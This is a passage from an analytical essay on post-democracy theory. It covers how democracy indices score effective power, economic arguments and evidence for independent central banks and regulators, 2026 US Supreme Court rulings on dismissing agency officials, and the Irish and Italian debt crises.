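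WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position* lists the question "Is political power distributed according to socioeconomic position?" as part of the egalitarian index. Gilens and Page tried to answer nearly the same question from surveys. But it is only one of three items on equal access to power, and QoG's *Egalitarian component index* shows that equal access is averaged with two other parts. A large change in the answer would therefore barely move the final score. Experts who rate the United States have probably heard of Gilens and Page's study, so their ratings are not independent confirmation of it.

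Nord and colleagues define electoral democracy as requiring, among other things, that "elected officials wield political power de facto". The items behind that part of the index mostly record how presidents, prime ministers and legislators get their jobs, and whether they can appoint and dismiss ministers. None compares the power of national politicians with that of companies, creditors or central banks, so a country whose ministers decided very little could still receive full marks.

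### What the 2026 scores show

The United States had the largest fall of any country in the 2026 edition. Its liberal score dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which V-Dem calls by far the country's largest one-year drop since 1789. Its electoral score fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, partly because experts rate elections only in years when one takes place, so the 2025 score still uses their ratings of the 2024 election.

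The worst losses were in checks on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. If they are right, an elected office gained power from the bodies that restrain it, whereas in most post-democracy theories elected offices have lost power to others. A fall in the liberal index is thus poor evidence for those theories, and the index could even rise if a government gave more decisions to independent courts.

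International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, groups its indicators into Representation, Rights, Rule of Law and Participation, and does not combine the four into a single score. Participation includes turnout, which V-Dem's participatory index leaves out. International IDEA takes many of its indicators from V-Dem, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

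International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025) reports that more than half of countries declined on at least one key aspect of democracy over five years. That is a low bar, because a country can fall on one measure and improve on several others. Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy worldwide faces its ninth year of net decline* gives a more telling figure: 2024 was the ninth year in a row that more countries declined than improved. The preface to International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy report* (2025) says that representation was still the strongest category but had fallen to its worst level in over 20 years. These figures are evidence of democratic backsliding rather than post-democracy.

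### Merkel's fifth part

The German political scientist Wolfgang Merkel (2004), in *Embedded and Defective Democracies*, divides democracy into five parts that support and limit one another:

- competitive elections in which every adult can vote
- political rights, such as free speech and the right to form parties
- civil rights, which protect individuals against the state and against each other
- horizontal accountability, meaning that government, parliament and courts check one another
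- effective power to govern, meaning that the people who win elections really do govern

He calls such a democracy "embedded" because its parts support one another and because a developed economy, an active civil society and membership of bodies such as the European Union help protect it.

The fifth part is closest to what post-democracy theory claims is lost. The other four can all be intact while someone other than the winners of a fair election makes the important decisions. Merkel mainly had in mind armies in Latin America and Asia that kept control of security policy after elections returned. He called the result "domain democracy" because a group outside the elected government has taken over a whole domain of policy. But he also lists landlords, entrepreneurs and multinational corporations as possible groups of this kind, which brings him close to Crouch's argument about the global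 firm.

Merkel thought that people in old democracies could take effective power for granted, but post-democracy theorists disagree. By 2019, Croissant and Merkel accepted in *Defective democracy* that established democracies had also suffered setbacks since the turn of the century.

The score for effective power only partly captures post-democracy, because citizens can lose control while elected politicians still govern. This happens if ministers use their power for donors, or if the main parties agree to keep an issue off the ballot. A high score would therefore not refute the theory, although a low score would support it.

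### Why the method of combining scores matters

Suppose experts did score all five of Merkel's parts, and a country received 0.9 for the first four and 0.2 for effective power. Its overall score would depend heavily on how the five scores were combined. The table compares it with a country that is good on all five parts and one that is mediocre on all five. The second row averages a sum and a product, as V-Dem does, but with equal weights.

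| Method | All five parts at 0.9 | Four at 0.9, effective power at 0.2 | All five parts at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Midpoint of average and product | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

A simple average gives a country whose elected government controls almost nothing the same score as one with moderate faults throughout. The other methods give the two countries different scores, though the geometric mean still gives the first a fairly high 0.67.

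The right way to combine the scores depends on whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Knutsen and colleagues follow the rule of multiplying scores when each part is necessary for a high level of democracy. Merkel's theory suggests using the minimum, since he argues that serious damage to one part changes how the whole system works. But the minimum makes the score depend on a single rating, and effective power would be difficult to rate. If experts could only place it between 0.1 and 0.5, the minimum would have the same range, while the average would vary only from 0.74 to 0.82.

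All of this assumes that researchers have measured effective power. If they leave it out, the average, the geometric mean and the minimum of the other four parts are all 0.9.

### The dispute over backsliding

Experts may also be wrong about the things they do rate. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for the reported decline of democracy in facts that need little judgement, and found hardly any sign of it. Governing parties have lost elections at a roughly constant rate since about 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

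Little and Meng suspect that growing news coverage of backsliding has made experts stricter. V-Dem's model can correct for one harsh expert, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If all the experts became stricter at once, scores would fall even if democracy had not declined. Little and Meng acknowledge that leaders may instead have switched to subtler ways of undermining democracy, which Little and Meng's indicators would miss.

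Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, concede that the model probably could not correct for a shift shared by all of a country's experts, but they find little sign of one. If experts had generally become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, the electoral index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Experts can also revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4 per cent had done so since 2019, and their revisions were not generally more pessimistic.

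The uneven pattern is good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally. It is weaker evidence against a bias driven by news coverage, because journalists write far more about Hungary than about most countries, and that coverage could make experts harsher only there. The lack of revisions may just mean that experts seldom go back to old answers.

Knutsen and colleagues also criticize the index that Little and Meng built from 12 of their indicators. It gives China a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and gives Turkey its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. These absurd results matter less because Little and Meng had warned against using the index for single countries. Missing data are a bigger problem for their global averages. Knutsen and colleagues found more gaps where democracy was getting worse, although they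 judged this by V-Dem's disputed scores.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict what the expert scores should be. They found some backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original scores suggested.

The size of the decline also depends on whether researchers weight countries by population. Nord and colleagues estimate that democracy is back at its 1978 level for the average person but at its 1995 level for the average country, because populous countries such as India have declined. V-Dem's steering committee stresses that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

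Neither side's indicators can show whether control has moved out of elected offices. Little and Meng treat the defeat of governing parties as perhaps the most important sign of democracy, but post-democracy theorists also expect governments to lose elections regularly, and claim that little changes when they do. The V-Dem items that have most often declined concern censorship and the repression of civil society, but a government can lose control of its budget to creditors without censoring anyone.

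### Measuring what a new government can reverse

Merkel's treatment of central banks suggests a more direct test, which is whether elected politicians can take back control of a decision. He does not count an independent central bank as a usurper, because politicians gave it its powers and could take them back without its consent. An army that secured its own privileges during a transition to democracy is different. Researchers could apply the test when a new government takes office.

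Researchers could first list the important decisions already in force that each new government had promised to undo. They could then record what share of these decisions the government has the means to reverse within one term, how often reversals happen, and how long they take.

Suppose there are 40 such decisions. The government could reverse 24 by ordinary legislation or ministerial order, so the reversible share is 60 per cent. Reversing the other 16 would require the consent of foreign governments or a special majority that it lacks. If it reverses 15 of the 40, the rate of reversal is 37.5 per cent, and researchers can calculate the median number of months those 15 took. They would also want to know why the government left the other nine reversible decisions in place. It may have changed its mind, run out of time or given in to pressure.

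Real cases vary widely in how easily a government can reverse an earlier decision. On his first day in office in 2021, Joe Biden signed an order to rejoin the Paris climate agreement, and the United States was a member again 30 days later. An ordinary law could have removed the ban on Medicare negotiating drug prices, but the ban survived two years of Democratic control of the presidency and both houses of Congress from 2009. A government in the euro area cannot change the European Central Bank's mandate on its own, because that requires every EU member state to agree to a new treaty. Merkel's distinction between delegating power and losing it is much less clear in such a case.

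Indices of central bank independence already record some of the legal obstacles, and researchers could keep similar records for decisions that governments hand to software. But Democratic Erosion (2025) warns in a guide that counts of events are hard to combine into scores that can be compared across countries. Events would also need different weights, since repealing a parking rule should not count as much as renationalising a railway.

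A high rate of reversal is not always a good sign. Orbán's government would have scored very well because it rewrote Hungary's constitution within about a year of taking office. A low rate may mean only that voters liked most of what the previous government did. Politicians may also avoid promising what they know they cannot deliver, which would make them look more powerful than they are. Researchers could reduce this last problem by also including decisions that most voters oppose in surveys, whether or not any party has promised to reverse them.

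## Comparative evidence on central banks and independent regulators

Most democracies let a central bank set interest rates without instructions from ministers, and many let independent regulators police markets. Economists argue that voters gain when politicians give up such decisions, and the evidence on inflation partly supports this. But the argument covers only some of what these bodies now do. A dispute in the United States also shows that power taken from an independent agency may go to a president without citizens gaining much control over it.

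### Why a government might tie its own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government free to choose the best policy each year can end up worse off than one that has given up the choice. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument for inflation in 1983. In a common version of the model, the government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

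L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

L is the loss, π is inflation in per cent, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. If inflation is higher than expected, real wages fall and firms hire more, so output rises above its normal level by π − πᵉ. The government would like output to be k percentage points above normal. The weight λ shows how much it minds missing that target compared with how much it minds inflation.

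People agree on wages before the government chooses inflation. With expected inflation πᵉ already fixed, the government's best choice satisfies π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, which gives π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ).

Suppose λ is 0.5 and k is 4. If people expect no inflation, the government chooses 1.33 per cent and output rises by 1.33 points. The next year people expect 1.33 per cent, so the government chooses 1.78. Inflation keeps rising until it matches what people expect, at π = λk, or 2 per cent. Nobody is then surprised, so output is back to normal and the country has inflation without any extra output. A promise of zero inflation would not help, because people know that the government would gain by breaking it.

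Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4 per cent. The last column of the table shows the loss calculated with the public's λ of 0.5.

| Who chooses inflation | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, when people expect zero | 1.33% | 1.33 points | 2.67 |
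| Government, once people have caught on | 2% | 0 | 6.00 |
| Central banker with λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0 | 4.08 |
| Nobody, because a rule fixes it at zero | 0% | 0 | 4.00 |

In this example, the public is better off because the banker does not share its preferences. Low responsiveness can therefore benefit citizens, though it makes recessions deeper. If a shock would cut output by 3 points, the government would allow an extra 1 point of inflation to limit the fall to 2 points. The banker would allow only 0.27 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.73 points. Choosing the banker is therefore a political decision about who bears the losses in a recession, even if everyone agrees that the model is right.

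Economists have questioned the model too. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), objected that he and his colleagues had never aimed for output above normal. If so, k is zero and delegation is unnecessary. Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegation merely moves the problem, since a government tempted to inflate will also be tempted to overrule or dismiss the banker. Rogoff's solution therefore works only if the banker is difficult to dismiss.

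### Independence and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 per cent. Italy, Spain and New Zealand had some of the least independent and averaged over 7 per cent. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm the wider economy.

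Researchers measure independence mainly by reading laws. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored central banks from 0 to 1 on 16 questions, including who appoints the governor, who settles disputes over policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. In rich countries, higher scores went with lower inflation. In developing countries they did not. How often the governor was replaced predicted inflation better there, since a law protecting the governor has little effect if governments ignore it.

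Ana Carolina Garriga (2016), in *Central Bank Independence in the World*, later extended the index to 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. With Cesar Rodriguez, she then studied 118 developing countries and found that legal independence did go with lower inflation there, most strongly in the more democratic ones. This may be because courts and newspapers in a democracy make it harder for a government to break its own law.

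None of these studies could assign independence at random. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial sector, which loses from inflation, produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. Germans' memories of the hyperinflation of 1923 could also have produced both. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence no longer predicted inflation once they controlled for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation. Panel studies, which follow each country over time, control for its fixed characteristics, but a government that has just decided to fight inflation may reform its bank and cut its deficit in the same year.

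*The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (Davide Romelli, 2022) examines when governments chose to make central banks independent, across 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Governments were more likely to grant independence when their neighbours had done so or when they were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund. These outside influences make it less likely that independence merely reflects a nation's dislike of inflation, although loans from the Fund usually come with other anti-inflation measures. The outside influences also raise the question of whether voters had much say in the reform.

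Evidence on political pressure comes closer to showing cause and effect. Thomas Drechsel, in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, counted presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials since 1933 and found that they peaked under Richard Nixon, who wanted looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that such pressure raised prices strongly and for years but had little effect on output, much as the model predicts. His estimate depends heavily on one president, though. In Turkey, a more extreme case, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pushed for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. War and energy prices contributed, but no other large economy in Europe came close to that figure.

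Independence therefore probably lowers inflation, but by less than the early correlations suggested. The studies cannot show how much inflation citizens would accept in return for a shallower recession.

### Majone's case for independent regulators

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, extended the commitment argument to regulation in the 1990s. Suppose a company is considering building a power line that will take 30 years to pay for itself, and the government promises fair prices. Once the line is built, the company cannot take it away, so a minister facing an election gains by forcing prices down. A company that foresees this will not build. A regulator with a fixed term and a legal duty to let efficient firms cover their costs makes the promise believable.

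Majone distinguished policies that can make everyone better off, such as preventing bank failures or unsafe medicines, from those that take from some people and give to others. He argued that elected politicians should keep control of redistribution, but that an unelected regulator can legitimately handle the other policies if its goals are narrow, it gives reasons, courts can review its decisions and other experts can criticise them.

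Fabrizio Gilardi tested the part of Majone's theory about commitment by comparing regulators' legal independence across Western Europe. Consistent with the theory, governments gave more independence to regulators of utilities such as electricity and telephones, where investors have the most to fear from broken promises. But Martino Maggetti (2007) found in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to act independently of politicians. He also examined independence from the regulated companies, which matters more for Crouch's thesis because a regulator that ministers cannot control may still depend on an industry for information and future jobs.

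Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix (2006) objected that few policies leave nobody worse off. Even if power prices cover the company's costs, someone still has to decide how much households and factories each pay. Governments can use Majone's rule to choose which decisions to keep only if someone first decides which effects are too small to matter, and that will often be the regulator.

### Blame, technical language and bond purchases

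Several British political scientists gave a less flattering explanation of why politicians delegate. Peter Burnham (2001), in *New Labour and the Politics of Depoliticisation*, described depoliticisation as a way of governing in which ministers distance themselves from the politics of a decision. They escape blame for high interest rates, for example, but keep considerable influence by setting goals and making appointments. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller (2006) added that politicians can do the same by adopting a binding rule or persuading people that there is no alternative. Colin Hay (2007), in *Why We Hate Politics*, argued that citizens who keep hearing that large decisions are technical have good reason to lose interest in politics.

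Delegation seems to reduce blame, though not by much. Oliver James and colleagues (2016) told about a thousand English citizens about badly maintained streets. Those told that a separate unit inside the council managed the work blamed councillors less than those told that councillors managed it themselves, but no less than those told nothing about who was in charge. Handing the work to a private firm did not reduce blame.

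The bond purchases that followed the 2008 financial crisis are a good test of both parts of the critique. With interest rates close to zero, central banks created money to buy bonds, mainly those of their own governments. This lowered long-term interest rates and raised the prices of shares and houses. The Bank of England started buying in March 2009 and eventually held £895 billion of bonds.

The claim about blame does not fit this case well. The finance minister, Alistair Darling, authorised the purchases in public letters and promised that the Treasury would cover any losses. Later governments benefited because the Bank's support for the economy made it easier to cut public spending, but they had not hidden their part in the scheme.

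The claim about distribution is stronger. In 2012 the Bank reported to a parliamentary committee that its purchases had raised the value of shares and bonds, and that the richest 5 per cent of households held 40 per cent of such assets outside pension funds. Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates (2018), economists at the Bank, later estimated that the purchases and interest rate cuts together had raised wealth by an average of about £350,000 for the richest tenth of households and £3,000 for the poorest tenth. In percentage terms, however, the gains were similar across groups, lower unemployment helped people with few assets, and overall inequality barely changed.

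Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the policy favoured the rich depends on whether one measures its effects in pounds or percentages, and on the alternative. The purchases probably helped most people compared with doing nothing, but they favoured property owners compared with sending every household an equal sum. The Bank could not have chosen equal payments alone, and Parliament never voted on the choice, although it would have voted on a tax cut of similar size.

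Taxpayers also carried a risk that few knew about. By 2022 the purchases had earned the Treasury about £124 billion, but the scheme began to lose money when interest rates rose. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has since projected a net lifetime cost of over £100 billion. In the euro area, the European Central Bank went further and used its lending to press indebted governments for reforms.

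### Tucker's conditions for legitimate delegation

Paul Tucker was deputy governor of the Bank of England during these purchases. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he accepts much of the criticism and asks when a democracy may properly give power to people it cannot easily remove. His conditions include a goal that can be stated clearly and is broadly accepted by society, a real commitment problem, and tools that experts expect to work. The agency must not make large choices about distribution or values, and legislators must be able to supervise it. He also wants lawmakers to decide in advance what happens in an emergency, when an agency is most likely to exceed its mandate.

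The table applies the main conditions to the Federal Reserve's interest rate policy and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. The judgements are not Tucker's own.

| Condition | Federal Reserve, interest rates | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and accepted goal | Mostly met, though the Fed chose its 2% inflation target itself | Not met, since commissioners decide which business methods are "unfair" |
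| Problem of commitment | Met | Partly met, since a president might spare friendly firms |
| Tools that should work | Met | Met for lawsuits, uncertain for broad rules |
| No large distributive choices | Mostly met | Not met for broad rules |
| Supervision by legislators | Met through regular hearings | Met through hearings and the annual budget |

One example of the FTC's weakness is its 2024 vote to ban most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, which by its own estimate covered about 30 million workers. The ban may have been good policy, but it would have moved a great deal of bargaining power from employers to workers, and on Tucker's view Congress should make that choice. A federal court blocked the ban before it took effect. The Federal Reserve also does worse if the test includes its bond purchases or its emergency loans to particular markets.

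### American rulings on dismissal

The United States has recently tested how far a president can take control of both bodies. Under a 1914 law, a president could remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress later relied on it when creating other agencies. In March 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

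One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 case. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too.

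On the same day, the Supreme Court protected the central bank by ruling five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board. She denies the allegations and says he tried to remove her because he wanted lower interest rates. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. Roberts held that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that "cause" for dismissal must be substantial. Otherwise any past mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would consider the risk of dismissal when they voted.

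Roberts's account of history closely resembles the economists' argument. The Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless, and it then had to "tie its own hands" by giving that power to a bank run by private directors. He concluded that the Federal Reserve follows in this tradition and that its protection is therefore constitutional.

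Several justices thought the two rulings did not fit together. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Federal Reserve also writes and enforces binding rules for banks, which looks much like the executive power for which the FTC lost its protection. Slaughter complained that "somehow Wall Street is special and gets special treatment", according to Fritze and Cole (2026), in *Takeaways from the Supreme Court’s decisions expanding Trump’s firing power*. Crouch would probably agree with her. Tucker's conditions offer a better reason for treating interest rates differently, but the court relied on history, so an agency with a narrow and widely accepted goal could still lose its protection.

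Cook's position remained uncertain in December 2026. The court had not decided whether the allegations, if true, would justify her dismissal, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) noted that a president who prepares the case more carefully may still succeed. The White House renewed its effort to remove her in August. In October Trump set up a committee of three administration officials to advise on whether there was cause, and it scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook refused to attend and that her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision".

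### Who gains when power is taken back

Elected politicians can take back delegated power, and in the United States they have done so. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the national bank's charter in 1832 and won re-election a few months later in a campaign where the bank was a central issue. In 2010 Congress limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, which now needs the Treasury's approval and cannot be used to rescue an individual firm. In both cases they acted openly, and voters could judge them for it.

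The ruling against Slaughter, by contrast, gave the president control of an independent commission to which Congress had delegated power. Congress could still reclaim that power in principle by abolishing the FTC, narrowing its authority or requiring that some decisions win a vote from the minority party's commissioners. But Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in his concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his own power, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses. Earlier presidents could also veto such laws, but they had less to lose by signing them. Merkel's test is whether politicians can reclaim a power without the holder's consent, and Congress is now less able to do so.

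Roberts would reply that citizens have gained, because they elect the president and now know whom to blame for what the FTC does. This argument is serious because few voters could have named an FTC commissioner, and none could vote one out. A president who campaigns against a regulator's policy and wins can now change it within weeks instead of waiting for seven-year terms to expire.

The link from voters to the agency is still weak. Voters choose a president on thousands of questions at once, and competition law seldom decides the election. A president in a second term cannot run again. Citizens also elect Congress, which wrote the protection into law. Roberts himself noted that agencies free of presidential oversight often become more subservient to Congress. If so, voters already had some influence over the FTC through their representatives, and the ruling weakened that influence. Justice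 Sonia Sotomayor said in her dissent that the president's new power came from "six justices on this court, not the people or the Constitution", according to WTTW News' *Supreme Court Says Fed’s Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026).

The ruling has certainly increased presidential control. To show that popular control has grown as well, researchers would need to find that the agencies' decisions now change with public opinion, including on issues where the president and most voters disagree. The commissions have worked under the new rule for only a few months, too short a time to tell.

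More popular control over the Federal Reserve might not give voters what they want. If a president could dismiss governors at will, interest rates would follow the president's preferences, and in the model inflation would rise back from 0.4 to 2 per cent without any lasting gain in output. Voters who dislike inflation might reasonably prefer to leave interest rates to people they cannot remove, provided that Congress can change the arrangement if voters change their minds.

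## Debt crises and mobile capital: case studies of constrained governments

Politicians chose to let central banks set interest rates, but they have less choice about the demands of lenders, or of companies that can invest elsewhere. Mair came to think that such outside demands were a main reason elected governments disappoint their voters. Under financial pressure, governments in Ireland, Italy, Greece and Britain changed course or fell between 2008 and 2022. The four cases support his view to very different degrees.

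### Responsive and responsible government

In *Representative versus responsible government*, Mair (2009) separated two things people expect of a government. They expect it to be responsive, doing what public opinion demands, and responsible, acting prudently and consistently and honouring treaties, debts and its predecessors' decisions even when they are unpopular. In 1964, the British political scientist A. H. Birch had described these as qualities that a good system combines. Flinders and Judge explain in *Fifty Years of Representative and Responsible Government* that Birch relied on parties to turn voters' wishes into policy and to answer for any gap between those wishes and the policy.

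Mair gave three reasons why parties could no longer both govern responsibly and respond to voters. Governments had taken on more outside commitments, especially in the European Union. Karremans and Lefkofridi (2020), in *Responsive vs Responsible*, point out that a newly elected government cannot cancel an EU decision that its predecessor accepted. Public opinion had also become harder to read as voters stopped thinking and voting as members of large groups. Finally, few parties still had followers loyal enough to accept a broken promise when asked. Mair expected established parties to govern responsibly without responding to voters, and populist parties to do the reverse.

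His critics reply that populist parties have also held office, as in Austria. A deeper problem is that "responsible" covers two duties. Karremans and Lefkofridi start from a definition in which a responsible party considers both its country's long-term needs and the claims of people outside the national electorate. These can conflict, because a country may be better off in the long run if it refuses to pay some of its foreign creditors.

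### Why lenders and investors might limit a government

The economist Dani Rodrik argued in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (2000) that a country can have only two of three things: deep integration with the world economy, national sovereignty and democratic politics. If it chooses integration and sovereignty, it must adopt the rules investors and traders prefer, and voters lose their say. It could keep democracy and integration by moving decisions to a democratic world government, or keep democracy and sovereignty by restricting trade and capital flows, as most countries did after 1945. Rodrik offered this trilemma as a broad argument rather than a proof. Joshua Aizenman and Hiro Ito later tested it with numerical indices and found the three-way conflict only in developing countries. In rich countries, they found a trade-off between integration and sovereignty, while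 democracy stayed high.

In *Buying Time* (2014), the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argues that an indebted state has two constituencies. It needs the loyalty of its citizens, who vote every few years and expect public services, and the confidence of its creditors, who live in many countries, can sell their bonds on any day and expect interest. Streeck thinks that creditors increasingly win. The two groups overlap more than he suggests, however, since pension funds lend ordinary workers' savings to governments.

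According to a third theory, structural dependence, even a government without debts relies on private owners to invest, because investment brings jobs and tax revenue. If a government taxes profits heavily, owners invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Politicians of every party will therefore protect profits, even if no one lobbies them.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein found this reasoning incomplete in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), because some taxes do not discourage investment. The table shows why, using invented figures for a shareholder who has €100 of profit and can spend it now or invest it for a year at 10 per cent.

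| Tax | Spends now | Invests and spends in a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €110 | 10% |
| 40% of all profit | €60 | €63.60 | 6% |
| 40% of profit that is not reinvested | €60 | €66 | 10% |
| The same tax, announced now but starting next year | €100 | €66 | −34% |

An ordinary profit tax gives an owner less reason to invest now and spend later. A tax that spares reinvested profit takes the same share whenever she spends, so it leaves her incentive to invest unchanged. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that almost any division of income between owners and workers is compatible with continued investment once the right taxes are in place. But as the last row shows, owners who see such a tax coming will take their money out first. A reforming government is therefore most exposed to capital flight from the time it looks likely to win until its tax law takes effect.

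The result concerns how much owners invest, and is less reassuring about where they invest. A company with a very profitable patent can still record its profits in a country that taxes them less.

### Ireland, 2008–2011

Mair (2011), in *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties*, uses his own country, Ireland, as the example. Its crisis began with the government's own decision. On 30 September 2008, two weeks after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed, the government guaranteed nearly all the liabilities of the Irish banks, worth about twice the country's annual output. Eichengreen (2015), in *The Irish Crisis and the EU from a Distance*, finds no sign that European officials took part in that decision.

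Eichengreen notes that the government could have guaranteed only deposits and new loans, leaving existing bondholders to take losses, or seized the two worst banks and protected the rest. But ministers believed the managers of Anglo Irish Bank, who said the bank was only short of cash, and the European Central Bank (ECB) offered no clear alternative.

By the autumn of 2010 Ireland's banks depended on emergency loans that the ECB could stop. On 19 November the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that the loans would continue only if Ireland promised in writing to seek a rescue, according to BBC News' *ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters*. Ireland applied two days later and agreed a package worth €85 billion. The Irish news site The Journal reports that the ECB has since maintained that the scale of the domestic crisis, not the letter,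 pushed Ireland into the programme. The banks' losses probably made a rescue unavoidable, but the letter left the government little choice about when to ask for one.

Outside control is clearest in the treatment of bondholders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed that investors holding €19 billion of unguaranteed senior bank debt should lose about half of it, and the Irish government agreed. The ECB objected that banks elsewhere in the euro area might then struggle to borrow, and it prevailed. Irish taxpayers bore about €9.5 billion in losses that both their government and the IMF had wanted investors to take. The IMF is not a reckless institution, so both sides could claim to be acting responsibly in this dispute over who should pay.

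Parliament passed the budget measures agreed with the lenders before the general election of 25 February 2011. The governing party, Fianna Fáil, fell from 41.6 to 17.4 per cent of the vote and from 77 seats to 20. Fine Gael and Labour took office after promising to renegotiate. Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, the ECB board member named in Mair's title, had warned against renegotiating in an interview with Beesley, *Ireland's meltdown is the outcome of the policies of its elected politicians*. He said it would be "dramatic" if Ireland broke its promises just because its government had changed.

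Ireland's new government kept to the austerity plan but won better terms. It obtained lower interest rates in 2011 and kept its 12.5 per cent corporation tax, although French and German leaders had wanted an increase in return for concessions. In 2013 it exchanged the notes the state had used to rescue its worst banks for bonds lasting 27 to 40 years. This reduced the value of that debt by about a third, according to the estimate Eichengreen cites.

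Mair's account fits the bondholder dispute well, but the election supports it less. FitzGibbon, in *The Irish General Election of 25th February 2011*, judges that most voters accepted the need for the package, and the parties that wanted to abandon or reverse it won only about 12 per cent. Voters wanted better terms, and the terms did improve somewhat.

Andeweg adds Iceland to Mair's examples on the grounds that it had to compensate Britain and the Netherlands for a failed bank, Icesave, after voters had twice rejected the terms in referendums. But Iceland's voters largely got their way. In 2013 a European court ruled that the Icelandic state had no duty to pay, and the failed bank's assets covered most of the claims.

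### Italy, 2011

Italy needed no rescue loan in 2011, and its government collected more than it spent, excluding interest payments. Its weakness was a public debt of about 120 per cent of annual output. In August, Trichet and his chosen successor, Mario Draghi, sent Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi a confidential letter asking for faster budget cuts and changes to pensions and employment law. The ECB began buying Italian bonds a few days later.

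Investors kept selling Italian bonds. On 8 November Berlusconi won a vote on the public accounts only because the opposition abstained. Just 308 of 630 deputies voted with him, which showed that he had lost his majority. The next day the interest rate on ten-year bonds passed 7 per cent. He resigned on 12 November, and President Giorgio Napolitano appointed Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, who formed a cabinet with no elected politicians. The lower house approved it by 556 votes to 61.

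A rate of 7 per cent applied only to new borrowing, so it did not bankrupt Italy immediately. If a seventh of the debt came due each year, an extra 3 percentage points of interest would cost about 0.5 per cent of output in the first year and 3.6 per cent a year once Italy had replaced all its old bonds. The immediate danger was that investors would stop lending altogether.

Italy could have held an early election, as Spain did that same month under similar pressure, but its parties preferred to let outsiders make the cuts. Members of parliament chose, under duress, to give up the decision, and they could have voted Monti out at any time.

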